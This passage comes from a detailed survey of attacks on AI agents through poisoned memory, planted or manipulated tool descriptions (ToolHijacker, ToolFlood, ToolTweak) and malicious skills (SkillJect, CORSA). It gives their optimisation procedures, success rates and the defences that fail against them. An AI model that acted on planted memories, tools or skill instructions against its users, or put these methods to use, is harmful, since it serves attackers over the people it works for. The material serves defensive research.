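| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The comparison puts MINJA at a disadvantage because the attack relies on planting many records over a series of queries. Still, the drop from the first row to the others suggests that results from memories that store everything are a poor guide to memories that rewrite what they store.

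Increasing the number of genuine records from 1,000 to 7,000 offered little protection. The planted record still ranked first for over 95% of triggered queries, presumably because few genuine records lie near the triggered region. Success rates were also still 90% or more after 40 further rounds of conversation in which the system merged, updated or deleted memories.

Triggers transferred well between most embedding models. They transferred worst to aMPNet, which was also the most resistant to GASLITE. Models with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack.

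### Testing actual memory designs

The *MemoryDojo* benchmark follows a single poisoned tool result through five open-source memory systems. The agent does a series of tasks, such as managing a calendar or making payments. During the first task, the attacker adds text to one tool result to try to make the agent do something, such as send a particular email or transfer $10. The attacker does nothing after that, so the text can influence later tasks only through memory.

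Yang and colleagues also used a language model to improve the attacker's text. They gave it a description of the memory system and feedback on whether the text had failed at storage, at retrieval or afterwards, and had it practise on separate synthetic tasks. This optimises the wording for the whole process, not just the embedding.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna. The first four columns of figures are for the improved text and tasks in one domain, such as banking. In the next column, the tasks come from four domains, and in the last, the memory also starts with about 48 harmless conversations. "Goal reached" is the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

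| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, later tasks | Goal reached if retrieved | Goal reached, one domain | Goal reached, mixed domains | Goal reached, after long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
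| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The storage and retrieval figures include fragments of the attacker's text as well as complete copies, so some of what the agents retrieved may have been harmless.

Mem0's 21.0% is far below the 91–95% in Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests, but the figures are not directly comparable. Those tests used only queries that contained the trigger, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task. A trigger makes retrieval reliable, but the attacker has to get it into the query. Without a trigger, the planted text has to match whatever the user asks.

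The low rates in the last column still add up over many tasks. With Memora, the attacker succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of runs.

Letta keeps a block of core memory that the agent sees in every session, whatever the query. Planted text that gets into that block therefore reaches the agent even if it doesn't resemble the query. In the mixed-domain test, the other four systems became less affected as more sessions passed after the attack, but Letta stayed at about 15% even after more than 30 sessions.

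Whether the text gets into that block depends on when it is added. When Yang and colleagues added it halfway through a single-domain run instead of at the start, Letta's rate fell from 46.3% to 6.7%, while Mem0's rose slightly. Letta's rate was zero when the text came after the long history. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to core memory. A new user's agent may therefore be at much greater risk than one with months of history.

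**Retrieval through links.** Memora stores short facts linked to the full sessions they came from. In one run, its search returned 12 facts and the seven sessions linked to them. None of the facts contained the attacker's text, but one of the sessions did. That session was retrieved because a harmless fact linked to it matched the query. A filter that examines only the direct matches would miss the attacker's text.

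Graphiti can have the opposite effect because, although it also keeps whole sessions, its search returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, it had stored the attacker's text word for word, but none of the facts it returned contained that text.

The agents also copied the attacker's text into new records. Of the sessions in which A-Mem retrieved poisoned text, 37% involved only the original records, 13% only copies, and 50% both. Deleting the originals would have left poisoned text in the results of 63% of these sessions, and of 37–54% for the other four systems.

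The agent's language model also affects whether an attack succeeds. With Graphiti, GPT-5.4-mini received poisoned text in 38% of later tasks but carried out the attacker's goal in only 0.3%.

### Defences for memory

Perplexity filters, which detect odd text, and rephrasing have had mixed results as defences. Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and rephrasing of the user's query against AgentPoison. The attack's final effect still occurred in 47–62% of cases for driving and question answering, although rephrasing cut it to 17% for health records. Wang, Yang and colleagues paraphrased both the stored records and the queries. This stopped AgentPoison completely in their tests, but MemPoison still succeeded in 77–89% of cases. A strict perplexity filter reduced MemPoison's success rate to 40% but also discarded genuine memories, and accuracy on normal questions was 71%, compared with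 86% under the loosest filter.

A language model can check queries for signs of an attack, but its instructions must describe what to look for. Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to flag claims that one patient's data is stored under another's number. It caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 attack queries for shopping and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 normal queries on MIMIC-III.

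Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, argue that such checks miss planted records because many read like valid facts or policies and contain no command. They recommend strict rules on what an agent may store. In their benchmark, agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

Another approach is to compare memories with one another. A-MemGuard, for example, looks for records whose reasoning disagrees with that of related records. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) points out that this can't work for memories made up of facts, which have no reasoning to compare. Checking records one at a time can miss attacks like *MemIncept*, which plants several harmless-looking records that bias the agent only in combination.

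A defence that scores each record for trustworthiness depends heavily on the threshold. In Sunil and colleagues' tests, it either blocked every record or missed subtle attacks. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *MemPoison*, found that planted memories steered ten undefended agents towards the attacker's answer in 55–67% of cases. Cleaning the memory reduced the rate to 27% overall, but it was 8% at the first of three difficulty levels and 37% at the third.

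Srivastava and He propose that agents sign each record of a task they have completed and ignore unsigned ones, but they didn't test this. Signatures should block records planted through an outside file. They wouldn't stop MINJA, because the agent produces MINJA's malicious records itself and would sign them. Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over an account, but it doesn't block attacks that arrive through web pages or emails.

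The most encouraging result comes from a test on Hermes Agent, an open-source agent whose language model also decides what to store. Wang, Yang and colleagues presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models and 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, but only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the record in 20% of attempts. In an earlier test, where a separate system decided what to store and Claude only answered from memory, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways too, but a careful model may be more useful when deciding what to store than when answering.

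When prevention fails, *MemAudit* (2026) tries to trace harmful behaviour back to specific memories. The copies in *MemoryDojo* make this harder because the record that caused the latest harmful action may be one the agent wrote several sessions after the attack.

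## Attacks on tool retrieval and tool selection

A planted tool can do harm directly, because it runs code and receives whatever data the agent passes to it, whereas a planted document has to get the agent to do something harmful. According to *MalTool* (2026), a complete attack requires that users install the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does something malicious. The attacks below target selection, so their success rates don't measure how often they cause harm. Most try to get one tool onto the shortlist, or assume it is already there, and then get the agent to choose it. ToolFlood instead fills the whole shortlist with the attacker's tools.

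### ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues designed ToolHijacker for a no-box attacker who knows only which task to target, such as checking the weather. The attacker builds a stand-in for the victim's system from sample requests, invented tool documents, a surrogate embedding model and a surrogate language model. In the tests, five sample requests, each with four competing tools, were enough.

The attacker then writes a tool description in two parts, $R$ for retrieval and $S$ for selection. The retrieval part should make the description similar to all $m$ sample requests $q_i$:

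$$\max_{R} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{sim}\big(E'(q_i), E'(R \oplus S)\big)$$

Here $E'$ is the surrogate embedding model and $R \oplus S$ is the full description. This is the same average similarity that corpus poisoning maximises. The selection part should make the surrogate language model, $\mathrm{LLM}'$, choose the planted tool $d$ as often as possible from a shortlist that also contains the competing tools $D_i$:

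$$\max_{S} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}'(q_i, D_i \cup \{d\}) = d\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the model picks the planted tool and 0 otherwise.

Shi and colleagues solve both problems with and without gradients. Without gradients, a language model writes $R$ by describing a tool that would handle all the sample requests. For $S$, the program works through the sample requests one at a time, with up to ten rounds for each:

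1. An attacker model writes two new variants of every version of $S$ it currently holds, using feedback from the previous round.
2. The surrogate model chooses a tool for all five requests with each variant in place.
3. If a variant wins all five, the search ends. Otherwise the program keeps the ten best variants.

The gradient version starts from the same kind of text and improves $R$ with HotFlip. For $S$, it changes tokens to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

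$$L = L_1 + \alpha L_2 + \beta L_3$$

$L_1$ is low when the surrogate model is likely to output the planted choice, and $L_2$ is low when it is likely to produce the tool's name specifically. $L_3$ rises with the perplexity of $S$, so minimising it keeps the description fairly readable. The program also moves the planted tool around the shortlist during the search, so that the text doesn't depend on the tool being in one position.

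The tests used two catalogues, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. Shi and colleagues chose seven tasks in each, wrote 100 requests per task, and planted one tool at a time. The retriever was an OpenAI embedding model with $k = 5$. The table gives the share of requests for which the model chose the planted tool, for four of the eight models tested.

| Model choosing the tool | MetaTool, no gradients | MetaTool, gradients | ToolBench, no gradients | ToolBench, gradients |
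|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.7% | 99.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 91.9% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.0% | 79.6% | 70.0% |

Getting the planted tool retrieved was the easy part of the attack. On ToolBench, the tool reached the top five results for 95.1% of requests when the attack didn't use gradients and 97.3% when it did. On MetaTool, it reached the top five for every request with both methods. A plain description of a tool that does what users ask for is apparently relevant enough to be retrieved, so the attacker hardly needs an optimiser for this step.

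In a test on one task, a tool whose description contained only $R$ always reached the top five, but GPT-4o chose it just 5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick among five tools. With only $S$ from the gradient-free version, the tool reached the top five for 65% of requests, and GPT-4o chose it for 63%. When the description contained both parts, GPT-4o chose the tool for 99% of requests.

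The gradient-based version depends more on the surrogate model than the gradient-free version does. When Shi and colleagues optimised $S$ on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-70B selected the planted tool for 34% of requests, compared with 100% for the gradient-free version. An attacker without access to the target would therefore do better to have a language model write the text.

### Defences against ToolHijacker

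Shi and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, which train a language model to ignore instructions inside its data. The attack still succeeded in 93–99.7% of cases against StruQ and 87–97% against SecAlign. This kind of training probably isn't well suited to tool selection, because the model has to rely on the tools' descriptions to compare them.

Known-answer detection tells a model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat it, the text probably contains a competing instruction. This caught none of the planted descriptions. A perplexity filter on the whole description caught one of 28, and a filter that checks short stretches of text caught six, five of them from the gradient version. Each combination of catalogue and method had only seven planted descriptions, so the 85.7% miss rate the paper reports for one of these tests means six out of seven.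 In the published version, Shi and colleagues also test the detector DataSentinel and find it insufficient.

They attribute these failures to the lack of obvious instructions in the planted descriptions. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) disagree in *Spoofing the Toolbox*. In their tests, ToolHijacker's descriptions contained blunt orders to choose the tool, and a language model told to look for malicious descriptions flagged 85.3% of them. People also ranked them among the most suspicious. Four detectors built for tool catalogues flagged at most 8.5%, so whether the descriptions are caught depends on what the detector looks for.

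### Making a visible tool more appealing

Other attacks concentrate on the agent's choice and largely ignore retrieval. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, have a language model write batches of tool names, descriptions and parameter lists. They score each version by its invocation rate $p$, the share of sample requests for which an agent picks the tool, plus a bonus for improving on the version it came from:

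$$V = p + \lambda \, (p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a version that rises from 40% to 60% scores 0.70 and ranks above one that stays at 65%. The program keeps the highest scorers and generates new versions from them until one wins nearly every request or time runs out.

The paper's main success rate of 81–95% applies only to an attacker who knows the agent's field and its tools. The table compares this rate with those for metadata that a language model wrote without the iterative search and for an attacker without this knowledge.

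| Agent's model | Known field, no search | Known field, with search | Unknown field, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4% | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.4% | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The search adds only 4 to 12 percentage points when the attacker knows the field. Most of the effect comes from asking a language model for an attractive tool.

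Mo and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences. Rewriting the user's request made little difference. Warning the agent in its instructions to reject suspicious tools lowered the attack's success rate by at most 6.6 points when the attacker knew the field, but by 6 to 22 points when the attacker didn't. Their conclusion that both defences are nearly useless is therefore too strong when the attacker doesn't know the field. The published version of *Attractive Metadata Attack* reports that the attack also gets past auditor-based detection.

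In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) study a tool provider who wants more business than equally good competitors. The agent always sees five suitable tools, so there is no retrieval step, and each tool starts with about 20% of selections. The provider uses a language model to revise the tool's name and description over ten rounds, based on the competitors' descriptions and its own usage statistics. The table shows the best share reached, averaged over tools. The second column of figures shows results for adding a fixed passage of praise to the description, including claims about popularity and endorsements.

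| Agent's model | ToolTweak | Fixed praise | ToolTweak, then paraphrasing | ToolTweak adapted to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

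The fixed praise beat ToolTweak's automatic search on five of the six models, but it was easier to remove. Its share fell to 20–38% when a language model paraphrased every description in neutral language. ToolTweak withstood the paraphrasing better, perhaps because it didn't change tool names. Sneh and colleagues found that names matter a lot. In one test, two tools that were identical except for the last digit of their names had very different shares.

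Perplexity did not help detect the manipulated descriptions because they were slightly more predictable than the originals. They were also much longer, so a filter that combines length and perplexity might work, at least until attackers write shorter descriptions.

### Newer models

Most of these models are old. ToolHijacker's eight targets all date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant model in Mo and colleagues' tests, is from 2024.

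In 2026, Dai and colleagues repeated the older attacks with ten tools shown directly to the agent, and added their own, TSA. In TSA, a language model rewrites a genuine tool's description using examples of earlier successes and failures. The model also receives each version's perplexity, which it is meant to keep low. The table gives success rates on two sets of tools for descriptions optimised on Llama-3.3-70B.

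| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 67% and 64% | 74% and 51% |
| ToolHijacker | 81% and 89% | 72% and 62% |
| TSA | 92% and 90% | 75% and 75% |

GPT-5 was not generally safer than older models. TSA is also harder to detect than ToolHijacker. The detector that flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions flagged none of TSA's, and people found TSA's descriptions about as trustworthy as genuine ones. These tests did not include retrieval, but a description based on that of a genuine tool would probably be retrieved for similar requests.

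*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies tools that web pages offer to agents, gives some evidence that newer models resist attacks better. It compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, under five attack conditions that rely on how a tool is described. The average attack success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower for the newer models in three conditions and unchanged in the other two. The newer models differed widely. In one condition, the attack worked 78% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 38% on Claude Opus 4.6.

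Small changes in a tool description's wording can matter more than the choice of model. An exploratory test in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) used a language model as a router to choose which tools an agent would see. The model included a poisoned tool in all 39 tasks when the tool's description contained a direct order to include it, but in none when the wording was softer. A separate scoring model trained for the job included the tool in 62% of tasks with the direct order. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't treat a router's choice of tools as permission to use them.

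### Lower bounds on accuracy

An attack success rate describes one attack, and a better attacker might do more damage. *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tries to measure an agent's robustness to an attacker who keeps adapting. Its framework, ToolCert, simulates many attacks, counts how often the agent still picks a suitable tool, and reports the lower end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for that rate. For example, if an agent succeeded in 50 of 100 trials, the interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.60, and ToolCert would report 0.40.

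In each trial, the retriever picks ten tools from a pool of 300 genuine tools and a few planted by the attacker. The attacker sees which tool the agent chose, writes new tools in response, and tries again. The agent passes only if it chooses correctly in every round.

| Attack | No attack | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting more appealing tools | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
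| Filling the shortlist with near-copies | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The bounds are low after a single round, which is the most worrying result. The decline over later rounds is harder to interpret, because one mistake in any round fails the whole trial. An agent with an independent 80% chance of choosing correctly in each round would pass ten rounds only 11% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing.

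Yeon and colleagues describe the bound as a worst-case guarantee, but it accounts only for chance variation in these simulations, so a stronger attacker could push accuracy below it. The agents also used small models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

ToolCert is more useful for separating retrieval from selection. When Yeon and colleagues forced the correct tool onto the shortlist, accuracy under attack rose from 0.28 to 0.44. Better retrieval would therefore help, but these agents would still choose wrongly more than half the time. In another test, accuracy was 0.29 with embedding search, 0.14 with word matching and 0.24 with a combination of the two. In the text, Yeon and colleagues say the combination did slightly better than embedding search alone, which contradicts these figures.

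### ToolFlood

The near-copies in ToolCert can push the correct tool off the shortlist, but they are all close to one description. Jawad and Brunel spread their planted tools across the many ways users might phrase a task. For each query, they aim to place at least $k$ planted tools closer to it than the nearest genuine one.

The attacker can't see the genuine tools, so ToolFlood uses a fixed distance instead. A planted tool covers a query if its cosine distance from it, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, is at most $\delta$. If $N(q; M)$ is the number of tools in the planted set $M$ that cover query $q$, the attacker solves

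$$\max_{M} \sum_{q} \min\{r, \, N(q; M)\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M| \le B$$

$B$ is the number of tools the attacker can plant, and $r$ is the number the attacker wants for each query, normally equal to $k$. The minimum stops the attacker from wasting tools on queries that already have enough.

The program generates candidates by drawing 20 of the attacker's sample queries at random and having GPT-4o-mini write ten tool names and descriptions that suit all of them. It does this 1,000 times, producing 10,000 candidates. Because each description has to suit all 20 queries, its embedding tends to lie between theirs.

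The program then builds the planted set greedily, repeatedly adding the candidate that covers the most unfinished queries and dropping a query once $r$ planted tools cover it. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but the greedy method is a standard approximation.

Suppose $k = 2$, $\delta = 0.30$, and the attacker has three queries and four candidates at these cosine distances:

| Tool | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
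|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Candidate B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Candidate C | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Candidate D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Nearest genuine tool | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

- A covers all three queries, so the program adds it first. Each query now has one planted tool.
- B and C would each cover two unfinished queries. The program breaks the tie by adding B, which completes queries 1 and 2.
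- Only query 3 is left. C and D both cover it, and the program adds C.

The three planted tools now cover every query twice. For queries 1 and 2, planted tools fill both places on the shortlist. For query 3, the shortlist contains C and the genuine tool, whose distance of 0.26 is smaller than A's 0.28. The top-k domination rate (TDR) is therefore two out of three.

With $\delta = 0.25$, A no longer covers query 3. The program then needs all four candidates, but C and D together push the genuine tool off the shortlist for query 3, and the TDR is 100%. A stricter threshold costs more tools and hides the genuine ones more reliably. The same thing happened on ToolBench:

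| $\delta$ | Planted tools | TDR | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 282 | 94% | 96% |
| 0.30 | 149 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 71 | 64% | 78% |
| 0.60 | 16 | 14% | 34% |

### How many tools it takes

Jawad and Brunel tested the attack on a version of ToolBench with 11,759 tools. They chose ten tasks, such as validating email addresses, and used 100 sample queries per task to build the attack and 50 new ones to test it. With $k = 5$ and $\delta = 0.30$, the attack needed an average of 145 planted tools, or 1.2% of the catalogue, to cover all the sample queries. Planted tools filled the whole top five for 91% of the test queries, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as 95%, which doesn't match its results. The agents chose a planted tool for 95–96% of the test queries.

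The 145 tools behind the 1.2% figure cover only one task. An attacker would need about 1,450 to hide the genuine tools for ten unrelated tasks.

Generating and embedding the candidates for a benchmark cost only about $0.26, though, and the rest of the attack ran in about ten minutes on an ordinary Apple M2 computer. Much smaller sets also worked. The table compares ToolFlood with PoisonedRAG-style tool descriptions, which copy a query and add a relevant sentence.

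| Planted tools | ToolFlood, TDR | ToolFlood, success rate | Copied queries, TDR | Copied queries, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 64% | 15% | 54% |
| 10 | 61% | 81% | 38% | 67% |
| 15 | 71% | 86% | 54% | 85% |
| 25 | 81% | 93% | 72% | 88% |

An attacker who only wants the agent to call a planted tool therefore doesn't need full domination. On the smaller MetaTool catalogue, with ten planted tools and GPT-4o as the agent's model, the Attractive Metadata Attack, ToolTweak and ToolFlood all had success rates of 75–77%. Their domination rates were 45%, 28% and 76% respectively, so ToolFlood's advantage is that it hides the alternatives more often.

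The results for small sets of planted tools may be too high. With 30 planted tools on ToolBench, the paper's main results give a TDR of 84% and a success rate of 93% for GPT-4o-mini, but its separate figures for the ten tasks, also with 30 tools, average only 41% and 79%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. TDR varied widely by task, from 16% for financial questions to 72% for air quality.

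Flooding may work because genuine tools are not very close to the queries they serve. The average distance from a query to the nearest genuine tool was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the task, while ToolFlood targets 0.30 or less for its planted tools. People phrase requests differently from the way developers describe tools, which leaves room for planted descriptions written to resemble the requests.

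The attacker doesn't need the victim's embedding model. Jawad and Brunel used the small embedding model MiniLM to build 30-tool attacks, then tested them on three other models. The TDR was 78% on a Cohere model, 87% on OpenAI's larger embedding model, and 73% on a model trained specifically to match queries with tools. Attacks built with a large model did no better than those built with MiniLM, as one would expect when the planted text consists of ordinary, relevant descriptions.

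Guessing $k$ correctly matters more. An attacker who planned for five places dominated 82% of queries when the system returned five tools, but only 52% when it returned ten. Planning for ten places worked in both cases, with TDRs of 90% and 82% respectively, but required 311 tools. A developer could make flooding require more tools by having the system return more results, but the agent would then have more text to read.

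### Defences against flooding

Jawad and Brunel tested six defences on ToolBench, with 100 planted tools, $k = 5$ and GPT-4o choosing the tool.

| Defence | TDR | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard (filters out prompt injections) | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Embeddings combined with BM25 word matching | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates from the results | 74.6% | 83.6% |
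| Reranking for diversity | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher in the top five | 0.0% | 41.4% |

In the first row, the success rate is below the domination rate because GPT-4o sometimes called no tool, which doesn't count as a success for the attacker. This happened for 7.0% of queries under attack, up from 2.0% without an attack.

Prompt Guard had no effect because the planted descriptions contain no instructions. Word matching made little difference, presumably because descriptions written for the queries also share their words. Removing near-duplicates also did little, because ToolFlood's tools cover different variations of a task, so few are close copies.

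Diversity reranking uses a method called maximal marginal relevance. It fills the shortlist one tool at a time, each time choosing the tool $t$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda \, \mathrm{sim}(q, t) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{s \in C} \mathrm{sim}(t, s)$$

where $C$ is the set of tools already chosen and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The second term penalises tools that resemble earlier choices. Nothing precedes the first choice, so the most similar tool always gets first place, and under attack that tool is usually a planted one. In one example, a user asked for resources to track learning progress. Reranking replaced three of the four planted tools with genuine ones, but a planted tool stayed at the top.

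The reputation defence scores each tool by 0.7 times its similarity to the query plus 0.3 times its reputation. Jawad and Brunel gave genuine tools a reputation of 1 and planted ones 0.3. This gives genuine tools a 0.21-point advantage, so a planted tool's similarity must be 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.30 higher to match a genuine tool's score. Planted tools still filled the whole shortlist for more than half of the queries. A heavier weight on reputation would stop more of them, but it would also lower the ranking of good tools from new publishers, and attackers can try to build up a reputation before attacking.

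The cap on tools per publisher was the most effective defence. In this test, all the planted tools came from one account, so they could take at most two of the five places, which made full domination impossible. GPT-4o still chose a planted tool for 41.4% of queries, close to the 40% expected if it picked at random from two planted and three genuine tools. The cap therefore keeps genuine tools among the options but doesn't help the agent distinguish them from planted ones.

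An attacker with three accounts can defeat this cap by using two of them to take two places each and the third to take the last one. Opening three accounts is easy on open catalogues where they are free or nearly free. A cap therefore needs identities that are hard to fake, such as verified companies or accounts with a long history.

Attackers can also steal costly identities. Jawad and Brunel cite two attacks on npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their usual names. In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. But the cap would still apply to each stolen account, so an attacker would have to take over three accounts to fill the shortlist.

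## Attacks on skill routers and agent directories

Publishers distribute skills through open catalogues much like those for tools, but a chosen skill has more influence over the agent than a tool description does. A skill consists of a name, a short description, a body of instructions and sometimes extra files such as scripts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that an attacker can use the description to get the skill chosen, the instructions to redirect the agent, and the scripts to run code. Agents often treat web pages and tool results with some suspicion, but according to *SkillHarm* (2026), they are expected to follow a skill's instructions and run its scripts using their own access to files and login details.

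### How agents choose a skill

Some agents choose skills without embedding search. *The Router Within* (2026) describes how the coding agents Claude Code and Codex load the name and description of every installed skill and let the language model choose. This only suits small libraries. Public registries are much larger, with about 64,000 skills on ClawHub and 288,000 on LobeHub in May 2026.

For large collections, a skill router retrieves the best matches for a task, usually by embedding similarity, and may then rerank them. *SkillRouter* (2026) tested this design on about 80,000 skills and found that names and descriptions leave out information the router needs, so its router also reads each skill's instructions. This gives an attacker more text with which to influence the ranking, but malicious instructions in that text can also lower the skill's rank.

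*SkillJect* (2026) presents an attack that hides the harmful action in a helper script and rewrites the instructions until the agent runs the script. The paper states that the attack works only if the agent selects the skill, but the attack does not address how to get it selected. Using SkillJect, Najjar and colleagues found in October 2026 that a router cuts the effective success of skill injections by 87–97%. SkillJect's skills ranked first for 3.1% of tasks when built to steal data and 17.4% when built to manipulate the model's output.

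### CORSA

Najjar and colleagues then built CORSA, an attack that takes the router into account. The attacker can see the router's scores and knows which language model the victim uses, but doesn't have either model's weights. The attacker writes one skill for a group of related tasks, because a published skill has to attract many users whose exact requests the attacker doesn't know.

For a task $t$ and a poisoned skill $S$, let $\mathrm{Hit}(t,S)$ be 1 if the router ranks the skill first, and $\mathrm{Exec}(t,S)$ be 1 if the agent runs the harmful script. CORSA first looks for the skill that ranks first on as many tasks in the group $C$ as possible:

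$$S_A = \arg\max_{S} \sum_{t \in C} \mathrm{Hit}(t, S)$$

It then starts from that skill and maximises the number of tasks on which both things happen:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S} \sum_{t \in C} \mathrm{Hit}(t, S) \cdot \mathrm{Exec}(t, S)$$

In both stages, a language model reads which tasks failed and why, then rewrites the name, description and instructions but leaves the script unchanged. Starting with the second formula would work badly because almost every early draft would score zero, giving the program little to learn from. In the paper's tests, optimising both goals at once did worse, and so did writing the skill for a single task.

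The tests used 75 tasks in eight groups, eight types of harmful script and 2,000 benign skills, including the correct ones. The victim agent used GPT-5.4. The first row below shows results on the tasks used to write the malicious skills. The other two rows show results on 72 reworded tasks and 72 new tasks from the same fields. An attack counts toward the attack success rate (ASR) only if the malicious skill ranks first and its script runs.

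| Tasks | SkillJect, Hit@1 | SkillJect, ASR | CORSA, Hit@1 | CORSA, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0% | 10.0% | 32.3% | 22.0% |
| Reworded | 4.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% | 11.5% |
| New | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.9% | 5.4% |

CORSA's skills ranked first about three times as often as SkillJect's on the original tasks, but the agent was less likely to run their scripts. Dividing ASR by Hit@1 gives 68% for CORSA and 91% for SkillJect. Text that raises a skill's ranking seems to interfere with text that makes the agent run its script. Najjar and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. When they rewarded skills for blending in, the skills ranked first more often but the attack succeeded less often.

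On reworded tasks, CORSA's skills ranked first almost as often as before, but the agent ran the script in only 38% of those cases. The instructions apparently depended more on the tasks' exact wording than the ranking did. On new tasks, the ranking also got worse. The 5.4% figure is probably the best guide to what an attacker could expect with strangers' requests.

The poisoned skills also weren't very useful. With them, the agent completed the user's task 38.8% of the time on the original tasks and 11.8% on new ones, so some users would presumably remove the skill.

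Results differed widely from the average in some task groups. CORSA ranked first for 91.7% of document tasks but only 17.3% of data-science tasks. The document group has three tasks and the data-science group has 13, so part of the gap may be because narrower targets are usually easier to attack.

Some of the baseline figures look unreliable. For coding tasks with a data-theft script, the paper lists an ASR of 4.5% and a Hit@1 of 4.2% for SkillJect, although an attack can't succeed without ranking first. SkillJect's average Hit@1 also rose from 11% to 16% in a test with 780 additional distractor skills. Adding distractors can't improve a fixed skill's rank, so something else must have changed. CORSA's lead is too large for these problems to explain, but I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio.

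### Changing the router or the model

Najjar and colleagues also tested finished skills on routers the skills hadn't been written for, using one type of harmful script. Each cell gives Hit@1, then ASR.

| Written for | SkillRouter | BM25 | OpenAI embeddings | R3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter | 38.3% / 23.3% | 37.8% / 26.4% | 16.4% / 13.0% | 33.3% / 15.9% | 9.8% / 4.9% |
| BM25 | 37.8% / 15.0% | 51.8% / 31.4% | 20.3% / 15.1% | 38.3% / 27.2% | 14.8% / 13.7% |
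| OpenAI embeddings | 22.0% / 17.7% | 24.1% / 17.8% | 26.5% / 16.4% | 22.0% / 7.1% | 13.1% / 8.8% |

BM25, which only matches words, was the easiest router to beat with skills written for it. Qwen3-8B was the hardest to beat, but the table includes no skills written for it, which may partly explain the result.

The skills also worked on other language models, though less well. Skills written with GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2% on Qwen3.8-27B. When the agent ran in OpenHands, a different agent framework, the ASR was 16.2% for CORSA and 2.5% for SkillJect.

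### Skill scanners

A registry can inspect packages before it lists them. Najjar and colleagues tested two scanners on 24 CORSA packages, eight SkillJect packages and 2,000 benign ones. Each scanner can run with fixed rules alone or with help from a language model.

| Scanner | CORSA caught | SkillJect caught | Benign packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either scanner, fixed rules | 0 of 24 | 0 of 8 | 2.4–2.8% |
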